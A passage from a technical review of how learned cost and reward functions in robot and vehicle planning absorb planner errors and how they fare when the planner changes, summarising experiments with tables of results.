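| Short horizon | Penalises staying in the centre of the lane, though the true cost favours no lane | 86% |
| Local optimum | Lower penalty for collisions, higher cost for being far from the right-hand lane | 24% |
| Replanning not anticipated | Lower penalty for driving on the lane line, higher penalty for missing the target speed | 49% |

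Each change misdescribes the task. The first surrogate would penalise the car for being in the centre of a lane even on an empty road, although the designer does not object to that position. The lower collision penalty lowers the barrier to the better plan, as in the example of the broken-down van, so the car brakes and merges safely. But anyone reading the weights would think the designer had become more tolerant of crashes. In the last scene, the surrogate keeps the car at speed on the lane line until the other driver commits to a side, although the designer still dislikes driving on the line.

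Jain and colleagues repeated all three searches with a small random force acting on the car, like wind across a highway. The planner's model left the wind out, but the search scored drives that included it. In every scene, the surrogate brought the true cost to about the same level as without wind. Since each surrogate also had to correct the original fault, the test does not show how much it compensated for the wind.

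A terminal cost is the usual remedy for a short horizon, so Jain and colleagues learned one for the first scene. Adding it to the true cost reduced the true cost of the drive by 60%, and combining it with a surrogate reduced it by 80%. They conclude that the two are complementary, but the surrogate alone had achieved an 86% reduction. If the baseline is the same, adding a terminal cost to the surrogate did not help, as one would expect if both were compensating for the same short horizon.

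A surrogate that scores every step can still distinguish between plans that a terminal cost cannot. Sorg points out that a terminal cost depends only on a plan's last state, so two plans that end in the same state get the same correction. The distinction makes no difference if the planner's only fault is its limited horizon, but it matters when the planner also makes errors along the way, for instance because it samples only a few possible outcomes.

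The reductions in the table come from the starting state that the search used. To test whether the surrogates worked only from that start, Jain and colleagues kept the same planner but varied the car's initial position and speed, giving 24 new starts. In the first two scenes, a surrogate found from a single start still beat the true cost. In the third, surrogates found from fewer than five starts often did worse than the true cost, and they reliably did better only when found from more than five.

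### Fitting a short horizon to a long one

*ZipMPC* (Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the surrogate cost to the road ahead. A neural network receives the car's speed, heading and sideways position, along with the track's curvature for some distance beyond the planner's horizon. It outputs corrections to a hand-tuned cost, with separate values for each planned step. The short-horizon planner then uses the corrected cost.

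The demonstrator is another MPC controller with a hand-tuned cost and a much longer horizon. Training compares the first few steps of the two plans and backpropagates through the short-horizon planner, using the 2018 differentiable MPC method.

The table gives lap times in seconds on the training track and two new tracks. With the simple car model, the short horizon was 5 steps and the long one 25. With the detailed model, which includes tyre forces, they were 12 and 45 steps. The last column shows how much of the lap-time gap between the two horizons the learned cost closed.

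| Car model and track | Short horizon | Short horizon, learned cost | Long horizon | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, training | 9.09 | 8.39 | 8.29 | 87% |
| Simple, new track 1 | 6.89 | 6.31 | 6.27 | 94% |
| Simple, new track 2 | 9.54 | 8.82 | 8.79 | 96% |
| Detailed, training | 20.36 | 12.82 | 9.89 | 72% |
| Detailed, new track 1 | 15.12 | 12.00 | 8.72 | 49% |
| Detailed, new track 2 | 17.74 | 15.12 | 10.25 | 35% |

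With the simple model, the corrections worked at least as well on new tracks as on the training track. With the detailed model, they always helped, but much less on new tracks, so some of what the network had learned probably suited only the training track. Each planning step took about a quarter as long as with the 45-step planner.

The method also worked on a real 1:28-scale car without retraining. With a ten-step horizon and no correction, the car got stuck in the third corner, but with the learned cost it completed the lap and outperformed the 25-step controller. Rickenbach and colleagues attribute the better performance to small imitation errors and faster computation.

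The demonstrator's hand-tuned cost penalises distance from the centre line equally on both sides. In the learned cost, the network adds a term that favours one side of the track before right-hand bends and the other before left-hand bends. The long-horizon controller moves to the favoured side because doing so saves time later in the bend, beyond the short planner's horizon. The learned cost encodes this result of looking ahead as a preference for one side of the track.

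Rickenbach and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive the curvature. These did worse at very short horizons, but the gap shrank as the short horizon approached the long one. This fits the conjecture of Sorg and colleagues, since a planner that already looks far enough ahead gains less from information in its cost.

Rickenbach and colleagues trained a new network for every pair of horizons and did not test any learned cost at a horizon other than its own. The design makes such a test awkward because a network trained for five steps outputs weights for only five steps, so someone would have to choose the cost for a sixth.

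### Two opposite costs that work equally well

When overtaking, there may be no single best correction to the cost. In *ZipDrift*, Zhang (2026) simulated a car approaching a slower one on a straight track. The car's planner looks 5 steps (0.15 seconds) ahead, which is not far enough to include the slower car at the start, while the expert looks 30 steps ahead. Correcting the cost can make the car move left or right early enough. In 53% of 800 traffic situations, there were safe corrections in both directions, but a range of corrections between them led to a crash.

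A network trained by least squares predicts the average of the corrections it has seen. If half of them point left and half right, the average can point straight at the other car. When Zhang trained a network this way on a mixture of good corrections, using a single adjustable weight, it crashed in 43% of the test situations that had two safe sides.

ZipDrift instead uses one network to propose eight corrections and another to estimate the true cost of each. The planner then uses the correction with the lowest estimate for the next 2.4 seconds. In the full version, each correction consists of eight numbers that change the weights on sideways position and forward progress at different steps of the plan. To train the networks, Zhang ran the short-horizon planner in simulation for each situation, once with each of 64 random corrections and once with none, and recorded the true cost of every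 run. The method therefore needs neither a demonstrator nor gradients through the solver.

On 1,000 new situations, the uncorrected planner crashed in 28.3% of runs and ZipDrift in 0.74%. A network that predicted a single correction, in the style of ZipMPC, crashed in 3.4%, and the 30-step expert never crashed. An older type of generator with the same ranking step crashed in 0.76% of runs, so the improvement came mainly from proposing several corrections and ranking them. In a further test, the crash rate rose from 0.46% with 8 candidates to 1.12% with 64, because a larger pool more often contained a bad correction that the second network rated as good.

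The expert's consistency also matters. In about half of the situations where the expert had a solution on each side, the two solutions' costs differed by less than 0.5%. Zhang retrained the ZipMPC-style network with an expert that chose at random in such near-ties, much as a group of human drivers might. The network's crash rate on 200 test situations rose from 3% to 16%. ZipDrift was unaffected because it does not learn from the expert.

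The two safe sides make it hard to infer a preference from a learned cost. The designer prefers neither side, and a learned cost that favours passing on the left can result in almost the same true cost as one that favours the right. Which one the fit returns may depend on a tiny difference in cost or on the expert's starting guess.

Zhang kept the planner's horizon at 5 steps throughout, so the corrections were not tested with a longer one. A planner whose horizon reached the other car would choose a side itself, and a correction towards the opposite side might then interfere. The benchmark is also simple, with a straight road and one other car at constant speed, and Zhang did not run tests on hardware.

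### Matching the cost of a whole walk

Cai and colleagues match the planner's predicted cost to the measured one, rather than searching for the best behaviour or imitating an expert. They record a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, walking under its current controller. The measured total for each moment is the discounted true cost of everything that followed. The predicted total comes from running the planner's model over the next few recorded actions and adding the terminal cost. This avoids solving the planning problem during training, so each update takes much less computation.

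The weights on the final planned state rose considerably, which Cai and colleagues interpret as making up for the short horizon. The penalty on joint torques also rose, and the weights on following the planned foot movements fell slightly. The designers still wanted the feet to go to the same places, but following the foot plan less strictly leaves the planner freer to keep its balance.

In six trials with sideways pushes and a twist, the robot settled 31% faster with the learned weights than with hand-tuned ones, in 0.037 seconds instead of 0.053. The largest error after the pushes fell by 4.8% and the accumulated error by 6.8%. Over the whole walk, the tracking error fell by only 1.3%, and the error in forward and sideways momentum rose by 1%. These are modest gains over a controller already tuned by hand. Both controllers had the same horizon, and Cai and colleagues did not test the learned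 weights at any other.

### When nobody knows the true cost

All of these studies start from a cost that the designer has written down, and none infers a cost from a demonstrator whose aims are unknown. Sorg explicitly leaves aside IRL's task of finding out what a person wants and assumes that the designer already knows. ZipMPC comes closest to learning from demonstrations, since it fits a cost to another controller's behaviour, but that controller's cost is also known.

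Costs chosen on purpose show how far a well-performing cost can be from the true one, but not how often fitting to human behaviour produces such a cost. Jain and colleagues needed only 85 candidates to find a surrogate that understated the penalty for collisions. Fitting a cost to a human driver through the same planner could produce similar weights, because those weights make the car merge as a good driver would. The fit could also miss them, for instance if its gradient vanishes at the solver's local optimum.

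A cost fitted imperfectly to demonstrations also differs from an optimal surrogate. A search that uses the true cost rejects any surrogate that causes a collision in a simulated drive, because that drive then scores very poorly. A fit to demonstrations usually measures the distance between the planner's path and the demonstrator's, so half a metre of deviation counts the same whether it takes the car over empty road or into another vehicle. When the planner cannot copy the demonstrator exactly, the cost that fits best may therefore not produce the best driving.

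A designer who knows the true cost can also replace a surrogate easily. When the planner improves, the designer can search for a new surrogate from the true cost, or use the true cost itself if the new planner is good enough. An engineer who learned the cost from a human driver has only the recordings to work from. If those are gone, the engineer cannot tell from the fitted weights which part came from the driver and which from the old planner.

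## What has been measured when the planner changes

Few published experiments on control tasks reuse a learned cost function unchanged with a different planner, and most of those also change something else, such as the robot's body or its environment. Many more studies vary the planner but fit a new cost function for every setting.

### What a swap has to show

A bad result after a swap may only mean that the new planner is bad. The table uses the lane example to show what else to compare. It gives the total true cost of the car's driving over the lorry and the slightly slow car.

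| Planner | Learned weight (2) | True weight (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 7.75 | 18.75 |
| Fifteen steps | 8.00 | 7.75 |

The learned weight performs better than the true one with the three-step planner but worse with the fifteen-step planner. This reversal is the sign of an absorbed error, and seeing it requires all four runs. The gap with the fifteen-step planner is small in this case because the only mistake is one needless overtaking manoeuvre.

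Refitting the cost for each planner instead measures how good a cost can get with that planner. Xu, Gao and Hsu refitted for each horizon on Hopper, and Rickenbach and colleagues did so on their racing cars. Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026), in *CA-AC-MPC*, did the same with a simulated racing drone. A neural network takes the drone's state as input and outputs the coefficients of a quadratic cost for every planned step. A solver plans with that cost, and reinforcement learning trains the network through the solver. The drone's lap took 5.26 seconds with a two-step horizon and 5 solver iterations, 5.10 seconds with two steps and 10 iterations, and 4.98 seconds with five steps and 5 iterations. Training did not converge with ten steps.

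Buo and colleagues list a separate training time, between 21 and 37 minutes, for every combination of horizon and iteration count, so these lap times come from different costs, not from one cost run with different planners. They could have tested a change of planner by running the network trained with 5 iterations at 10, without retraining, because the number of coefficients depends only on the horizon.

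Path planning seems a natural place to swap planners, because any planner can use a map that assigns a cost to each patch of ground. *Watch This* (2016), which learns such maps for urban driving, cites three earlier projects as showing how easily learned maps work with existing planning systems, though that ease does not show how well the robot then drives. Other researchers fit the cost through a particular planner, often RRT*, which grows a tree of random feasible moves and keeps reconnecting it along lower-cost routes. *Incremental Adversarial Learning for Optimal Path Planning* (2018) uses RRT* to generate paths during learning and cites two earlier projects that learned navigation costs for it. RRT* approaches the lowest-cost path only as the number of samples grows, so a cost fitted through short runs could absorb the error left by stopping early. Running the learned map with an exhaustive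 grid search would test this, but published comparisons of one learned map under two planners are hard to find, for both off-road robots and city driving.

### One frozen reward in two planners

The closest thing to a direct swap comes from Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*. They learned rewards with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier D learns to tell the expert's state–action pairs from those of a policy in training. The policy's reward is −log(1 − D), so it earns more when the classifier takes it for the expert. If ρ_E and ρ_π are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy produce a given pair, the ideal classifier outputs ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), and the reward becomes

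r(s, a) = log(1 + ρ_E(s, a) / ρ_π(s, a)).

The policy used in fitting is thus built into the reward. If it matched the expert perfectly, every pair that either produced would earn the same reward, log 2, and a different planner could not use the reward to choose among those pairs. In practice the match was imperfect. Qi and colleagues found noticeable differences between the rewards that the expert and the trained policies earned, and reasoned that a planner could still exploit what the policy had missed.

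The reward was trained on four expert recordings per robot, thinned to 200 state–action pairs, and then frozen. The robots include HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The planner is a form of MPC that simulates candidate action sequences and chooses the one with the highest total learned reward. In one version, all the actions come from a random policy. In the full version, the GAIL policy proposes the first actions and chooses the later ones, and a learned value function scores the last state.

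| What used the learned reward | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with it | 3,506 | 4,059 | 3,847 |
| Planner with random actions | 319 | −284 | 2 |
| Planner with policy and value function | 3,633 | 5,240 | 4,403 |
| Expert, for comparison | 3,570 | 9,892 | 4,585 |

The random planner in the second row would probably fail on the true reward as well. A walking robot needs dozens of coordinated movements in a row, and random actions almost never produce them with so few candidates. Even the full version compared only 20 on Hopper and Walker and 2 on HalfCheetah. Qi and colleagues do not report a run of the random planner on the true reward, so their table does not show how much of the collapse comes from the reward. The scores are also erratic. When the researchers added slight noise to Hopper's movements, the random planner's score rose from 319 to 884.

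In the third row, a planner that used the same frozen reward and stayed close to the original policy outperformed that policy on all three robots, by 29% on HalfCheetah. A learned reward can therefore remain useful after the planner changes, at least when the new planner searches near the behaviour that the old one had learned. The value function, which GAIL's training also produced, may account for some of the improvement.

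Qi and colleagues also made the planner's model wrong after training by adding random noise to the robot's motors while the planner kept using the training simulator. On Hopper, moderate noise cut the full planner's score from 3,633 to 1,764 and the policy's from 3,506 to 1,360. With stronger noise, both scored about 600. The planner with the frozen reward was no more fragile than the policy, though both lost most of their performance.

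### Changing only the horizon

In a further test, Qi and colleagues changed only the planning horizon, simulating 0, 10, 50 or 100 steps with ten candidates each time, without refitting the reward, policy or value function. Neither 0 nor 100 steps gave the best score. The planner relies on the value function alone at 0 steps and almost entirely on the summed rewards at 100, so they conclude that both contain errors and that a moderate horizon balances them.

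The planner acted in the same simulator it used for planning, so a wrong dynamics model cannot explain the decline at 100 steps. One possible cause is double counting like that seen in the corridor. Another is that the planner compares only first actions and leaves every later action to the imitation policy. Over 100 steps, small errors in the other 99 rewards may hide the effect of the first action. Repeating the sweep with the true reward would help separate these causes, since a decline there too would point to the planner.

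Cao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the horizon along with several other things. Their demonstrator is a simulated optimal controller, so the true parameters are known. They used its recordings to jointly learn the cost, the dynamics and the limits on states and actions for a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor, a two-link arm and a rocket. They report training horizons of 10 to 12 steps for the first three systems and 40 for the rocket. They then froze the learned parameters and planned 20 steps ahead from new starting states, with random noise in the dynamics, 100 times at each noise level.

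The experiments compared two ways of fitting the parameters. The usual method compares the planned path with the recorded path, which assumes that the demonstrator chose all its actions in advance. If the demonstrator instead corrects its course after every disturbance, each disturbance also affects its later actions, and fitting a fixed plan to the recording distorts the parameters. On the rocket, the parameters moved further from their true values while the fit improved. The same happened on the cart and the quadrotor when there were limits on states and actions. The other method compares how the controls respond to deviations from the plan, and it recovered the true parameters almost exactly.

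In the new setting, the parameters from the second method performed on average about as well as the true ones. The resulting paths were at least ten times closer to the demonstrator's, by squared distance, than those from the usual method. This is good evidence that a fit can improve while the parameters get worse, and that the damage shows in a new setting. The damage can't be attributed to the horizon alone, since the starting states and the noise changed too, or to the cost alone, because Cao and colleagues found that the usual method had sometimes got the dynamics wrong instead. The second method's planner solved the same kind of problem as the demonstrator during fitting, so there was little planner error to absorb.

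### A new learner on an old reward

A reinforcement-learning algorithm turns a reward into behaviour, so it too is a planner in the broad sense, and a reward can depend on which algorithm the researchers used in fitting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for two common algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) simply tries to earn more reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also gives itself a bonus for keeping its actions varied, equal to α times the entropy of its policy. They show that if a reward that depends only on the state reproduces the expert through SAC, it must have the form

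r̂(s) = r*(s) + γ E[f(s′)] − f(s) + γ α E[log π(a′ | s′)],

where r* is the true reward, f is any function of the state and π is the policy learned in fitting. The two terms in f are a potential-based bonus like the one in the corridor. The last term is new. The average of log π is the entropy with its sign reversed, so this term deducts from the reward exactly the bonus that SAC will add. An algorithm without the bonus would feel the deduction with nothing to balance it. SAC itself, in a different maze, would earn a bonus based on its new policy, while the deduction still reflected the old one.

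Taken literally, the theorem proves less than this, because it assumes that π is the best policy for the true reward without any bonus. If there are finitely many actions and each state has a single best one, such a policy always takes it, so log π is zero for that action and nothing is deducted. A policy trained with SAC always stays somewhat random, so the effect is real in principle, but the theorem doesn't show how large it is.

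Zhang and colleagues recommend fitting the reward with PPO, freezing it, and training a new policy with SAC in the new environment. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does the same, using PPO because it recovers the reward stably and SAC because it needs less experience in the new environment. Zhang and colleagues report that in their maze tests, rewards fitted with PPO transferred well and rewards fitted with SAC had drawbacks. This supports their advice, but the maze layout changed at the same time as the algorithm, for instance from a passage on the right to one on the left. Isolating the algorithm's effect would require also training PPO and SAC on each frozen reward in the original maze.

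A learned reward sometimes fails even when the algorithm stays the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. An agent practised on the current reward, a simulated judge picked the better of two short recordings of its behaviour, the reward was updated to match the judge's choices, and the cycle repeated. The researchers then froze the reward, trained a new agent on it from random initial behaviour, and scored both agents on the true reward.

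On HalfCheetah, the new agent used SAC with the same settings as the original. Only the starting point of the search differed, because the original agent had improved while the reward was still changing, whereas the new one learned only from the final reward. McKinney and colleagues varied the original agent's total practice up to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. More practice made the original agent better and the new agents worse. The researchers trained 50 new agents for each amount of practice, so a few bad runs are unlikely to explain the result.

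They suggest that the cause is a gap in the data. An agent that trains longer between comparisons soon runs well, so most of the recordings the judge compares show good running. The final reward is therefore learned from few examples of the clumsy behaviour between lying still and running, and it guides an untrained agent badly. The recordings support this hypothesis. Those from the 8-million-step runs clustered at high true reward, while those from the 1-million-step runs covered the range more evenly.

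An experiment on a 400-cell grid, divided by a wall with a narrow opening, shows such a gap more clearly. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The solver changed here as well. The original agent learned by trial and error, while McKinney and colleagues computed the new agent's policy directly from the frozen reward. With a single neural network as the reward, some new agents did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. The original agents had seldom visited the outer half, where the network sometimes gave high rewards for no reason. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks instead, every new agent did at least as well as its original.

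The success of averaging the five networks is evidence that the failure came from random errors in unvisited cells, which differ between networks and largely cancel. All five networks learned from the behaviour of the same kind of agent, so a correction for that agent's faults would appear in all of them and survive the averaging. The failure did not occur on a smaller grid of 100 cells. There, new agents did slightly better than the originals, even when long training had made the reward less accurate by a standard measure of distance from the true one.

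A longer search can also spoil a reward that has passed a retraining test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed reward with feedback. Agents trained from scratch on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible behaviour in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than during the repair. The paper advises using the same number of steps for retraining as for the repair, which keeps the reward useful by keeping the planner the same. Belanger and colleagues gave similar advice for their energies.

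### Constraint costs in other bodies

The most encouraging results are for learned costs that only mark behaviour as forbidden, used alongside a reward the agent already has for its task. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) learn such a cost from demonstrations that respect the constraints. They train a policy under the current cost, raise the cost of whatever the policy does more often than the demonstrator, and repeat. As in other methods that fit a cost through a planner, flaws in how the policy is trained could in principle affect the learned cost.

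In one experiment, researchers fitted a cost with a simulated four-legged ant, then froze the cost and gave it to two other agents. One was the same ant with two legs disabled, and the other was a simple point robot with a different task, circling its starting place at a distance of ten units. Both new agents learned with a different constrained learning algorithm from the one used to fit the cost. They earned more reward and broke fewer constraints than with costs from three competing methods, by a large margin over two of the methods and a slight one over the third.

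All four methods had performed about equally well on the original ant, but two of the learned costs did much worse than the others when transferred to new agents. Performance in the fitting setting was again a poor guide to reuse. The comparison does not include a run on the new agents with the true constraints, so it does not show how close the best cost came to the ideal. The constraints in these benchmarks are also simple, and are often just limits on where the agent may go.

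Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, do make the comparison with the true cost. They learned a cost while training Point, a simple robot, then froze that cost and used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, from scratch. Both robots were trained with the same algorithm, PPO with a penalty that adapts to enforce the cost limit. The cost could depend on the robot's sensor readings of obstacles, boundaries and goals but not on its speed or acceleration, so the inputs meant the same thing for both robots. The tasks were Circle, in which the robot must stay within boundaries, and Goal, in which it must reach targets while avoiding obstacles.

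| Task and measure for Doggo | Trained with true cost | Trained with transferred cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, task reward | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle, steps in violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal, task reward | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal, total cost (limit 40) | 40.86 | 37.31 |

Doggo was at least as safe with the transferred cost but earned 26% less reward in Circle and 17% less in Goal. Each figure averages three runs, so the differences in reward are uncertain, but they fit a bias that Chirra and colleagues derive. In Circle, the evaluator (a script that knew the true cost) labelled whole episodes, marking an episode unsafe if any state in it was. Safe states that often occur in unsafe episodes can then look unsafe, which makes the robot overcautious. In Goal, the evaluator labelled single states, which rules out this bias given enough labels.

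The result is less informative about absorbed errors than it first appears, because the cost came from a classifier trained on labels of safe and unsafe states, without comparing a planner's output with a demonstration. Point's behaviour affected which states the evaluator saw, but not the correct label for any of them. A short-sighted or poorly trained Point could have left gaps in the cost, but training would not have adjusted the cost to offset Point's mistakes. The transfer from Point to Doggo shows that a learned cost can be reused when its inputs suit both agents and its labels do not depend on a planner.

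### A new cost in the same planner

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, ran the reverse experiment, keeping the planner and changing the cost. It used LeWorldModel, a neural network that turns each camera image into 192 numbers and predicts how they change after an action. The task is to reach a goal in a flat world of two rooms joined by a door. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidates, 30 rounds of refinement and a horizon of 25 steps. Its original cost is the squared distance between the 192 numbers predicted for the end of the plan and those of the goal image.

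In Singh's reproduction of the model, the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The distance between images stopped rising once the true distance passed about 80 units and began to fall beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the cost. Prediction error did not cause the lower success rate, since even 75 steps ahead it was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

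Singh did not change the image encoder, the predictor or the planner's settings, and tried two replacement costs. One recovers the agent's position from the 192 numbers with a linear formula and measures the distance to the goal. The other is a small network, trained on pairs of frames from the same recording, that estimates how many steps separate two images. The paper's statement that nothing was retrained refers to the world model, since both replacement costs needed a small fit, done separately for each version of the world model. The table shows the share of 50 goals reached.

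| World model | Goal distance | Original cost | Position cost | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's reproduction | 25 steps | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Singh's reproduction | 100 steps | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Original developers' version | 100 steps | 14% | 70% | 34% |

With the reproduction, the time cost removed the loss of performance at long distances. It was also about 24% higher for two places on opposite sides of the wall than for two equally distant places in one room, a distinction the position cost cannot make. With the original developers' version, the position cost did far better than the time cost. Singh attributes this to that version's less accurate predictor, because the time cost learned from real images but the planner applies it to predicted ones. The time cost's average error was 74% higher on predicted images than on real ones, compared with 3% higher in the reproduction.

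That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 34% in the table is for another time cost that Singh had also trained on imagined images, and its error rose by only 11%. One possible reason for the remaining failure is that the imagined training images followed recorded actions, whereas the planner tries thousands of other action sequences and picks those with the lowest estimated cost. A cost that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong on the few plans the planner picks.

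Neither replacement cost was fitted through a planner, so neither could have absorbed a planner's errors, yet the time cost still failed with one version of the world model. So if a cost fitted through one predictor fails with another, that failure alone doesn't show that the cost absorbed the first predictor's errors. The tests cover one simple environment and a single training run of each world model, but they are enough to establish this.

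### Telling planner error from other causes

Changing the planner can expose two kinds of error in a learned cost. An absorbed error occurs in situations that the demonstrations cover, where it offsets a fault of the old planner. An unexposed error occurs in situations that neither the demonstrations nor the old planner reached, so it does no harm until a new planner reaches them. The corridor's arrival reward is purely an absorbed error, because it fails at two steps of lookahead even though it was fitted to exact data for every cell. The error in the walled grid of McKinney and colleagues appears to be unexposed. The decline in glucose monitoring could come from either kind, since a longer search both gets closer to completion and reaches more states.

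Refitting the cost through the new planner doesn't show why the refitted cost works, if it does. It may work because it no longer corrects for the old planner's errors. But many fitting methods also learn from the planner's own paths, and with those methods the new planner's paths would also fill the gaps in the data.

A better test is to add demonstrations from the situations that the new planner reaches, refit the cost through the old planner, and switch to the new planner again. If gaps in the data caused the failure, the refitted cost should work with both planners. If the cost had absorbed the old planner's error, it should still fail with the new planner, as the weight in the lane example would even after a million demonstrations. The added data may also conflict with the correction for that error, making the fit through the old planner visibly worse, which also points to planner error.

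Experiments must also run the new planner with the true cost, to rule out the possibility that the planner is weak or the changed task is harder. Chirra and colleagues did this for Doggo, and Cao and colleagues did it at their new horizon. Qi and colleagues did not do it for their random planner.

None of these control studies measured all four combinations of cost and planner in the table for the lane example. Jain and colleagues come close, because they ran both the true cost and their surrogates with the five-step planner. Running the same two costs in the overtaking scene with a planner that plans over the whole task would fill in the other row.

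## Ways to keep planner error out of the cost

A fitted cost can absorb a planner's error only if the planner makes one, so an engineer can fit the cost with the best planner available, even if a different planner will drive the car. Fitting happens offline, so the solver can take minutes to compute a plan that the car must produce in milliseconds. If the car's own planner then needs a different cost, the engineer can search for a surrogate as Jain and colleagues did, using the fitted cost in place of the true one. If even the best available planner has a fault, the remedy depends on the fault.

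### Solving the planning problem properly

If a solver stops early, the fix is to run it until the plan no longer changes and then differentiate the optimality conditions. In the cyclist example, the learned cost must then have its minimum at the demonstrated 1 metre.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, measured how much inferring rewards through an imprecise planner can reduce the reward later earned. They inferred rewards from an optimal demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids, planned optimally with each inferred reward, and scored the plans on the true reward. The plans earned 98.1% of the maximum when the rewards were fitted through an exact, differentiable planner, and 86.9% when they were fitted through a neural network that had learned to plan. Some of the gap may come from short lookahead, because the network ran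 only ten rounds of updates.

Convergence doesn't help with a local optimum, because the optimality conditions hold there too. In the example of the broken-down van, differentiating those conditions at the gravel shoulder shows exactly how that plan would shift if the cost changed slightly. But that is the wrong plan, and the derivative contains no information about the free lane or the height of the barrier between them.

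Starting the solver from several points can bring the free lane into the comparison. If the fit runs the solver from both sides of the van and keeps the cheaper plan, the true costs produce the free-lane plan, so the fit doesn't need to lower the collision cost to match the demonstration. Starting only from the demonstrated plan would not be enough, because the solver would stay in the free lane even if the learned cost made the shoulder far cheaper. The fit would then provide no information about the choice between them. The weakness of using several starting points is the number of basins. Ten obstacles that the car can pass on either side give 1,024 combinations, and a fit that misses the demonstrator's combination may distort the cost again.

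A solver that samples widely needs fewer starting points, though a cost can still absorb its other settings.

If running the planner to convergence takes too long, the cost can be fitted across different numbers of steps. In the cyclist example, requiring exactly 1 metre after both 5 and 10 steps leaves only the steep cost with a = 10 and c = 1. That cost fails if the step size α doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so the fit should vary the step size too. With a at about 6.7 and c = 1, the car ends within half a centimetre of 1 metre for either step size after 5 or more steps.

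However, the steepness a now reflects the solver. If the demonstrator's own cost has a = 1, the learned cost overstates how much the demonstrator minds a deviation by a factor of almost seven. This matters when a planner has to trade passing distance against something else. Amos and Yarats changed the number of steps only after fitting, as did Exarchos and colleagues, so their experiments do not show how well this remedy works on larger problems.

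### Keeping lookahead out of the cost

If a terminal cost accounts for what happens beyond the planner's horizon, the engineer can discard or relearn that term when the horizon changes and keep the rest. But the demonstrations don't determine how to split the cost between the terminal term and the rest. A one-step planner in the corridor scores a move by adding the reward for the next cell to the discounted terminal value of that cell, and only the sum affects its choice. The learned reward can therefore still absorb the whole value function and leave the terminal value at zero.

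One way to prevent this is to restrict the reward, for instance to features that cannot make it rise steadily towards the goal, but such features may be too limited to describe what the demonstrator wants. Another is to calculate the terminal value from the reward itself. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) did this on a road network with 200 million states in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Their planner allows for noisy choices during the first H steps, which takes a lot of computation, and then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a faster exact search, to find the best remaining route under the same reward. Unlike MacGlashan and Littman's planner, this one always takes the destination into account, so the learned reward does not need to make up for missing lookahead.

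The horizon made little difference to the fit. In a test on a smaller set of cities, with the same type of reward network, the method predicted 46.8% of driving routes exactly with no noisy steps, 49.9% with one, and 50.1% with noisy choices all the way to the destination. The best intermediate setting reached 50.3%. Worldwide, the share of routes predicted exactly rose from 42.8% with hand-designed penalties to 49.6% with the learned reward.

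Barnes and colleagues also describe changing planners in practical use. They compute and store each road segment's reward once, then answer route requests with a fast graph search that has no noisy steps. The change is small, because fitting already used the same kind of search for all of the route except the noisy steps. They do not compare the two planners on the same frozen reward.

Another option is to fit one cost through several horizons at once. In the lane example, no single weight fits both the three-step and the fifteen-step planner. This misfit reveals the planner error but does not identify the true weight, 4, which also fails at three steps. One cost can fit all the horizons only if each has its own terminal value.

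*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind for modeling people crossing a simulated road (52 participants) and overtaking on a simulated highway (47). It trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy sums the reward over its own number of steps, from 2 to 10 in the crossing task and from 12 to 24 on the highway, and uses a critic, a separate learned estimate of long-run value, for the reward after that. Another network then learns how to weight the policies in each state. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the participant's action in held-out episodes.

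| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on the horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, changing with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions directly | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The improvement seems to come mostly from the policies. The shared reward correlated with the standard method's reward at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Two training runs of the new method agreed only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Kim and colleagues did not run the shared reward with a new planner.

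The depths are also less distinct than the name suggests, because the policies differ in how far they rely on an imperfect critic. A perfectly accurate critic would give the full long-run value at every depth, and all the policies would learn the same behaviour. The shared reward can still contain long-run value even when each depth has a critic. The method learns the reward through a classifier, as GAIL does. If the policy and the participant visit the same states equally often, the ideal classifier's reward is the logarithm of the participant's action probability. For a softmax demonstrator, that is the action's long-run score minus a number that depends only on the state, much like the shaped reward in the corridor. Such a reward can work at any horizon, but it is not the participant's original reward.

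Xu and colleagues chose the horizon by testing on held-out demonstrations. This helps imitation, but it does not keep lookahead out of the reward, because the arrival reward in the corridor example would pass the same test with a one-step horizon.

### One cost for several environments

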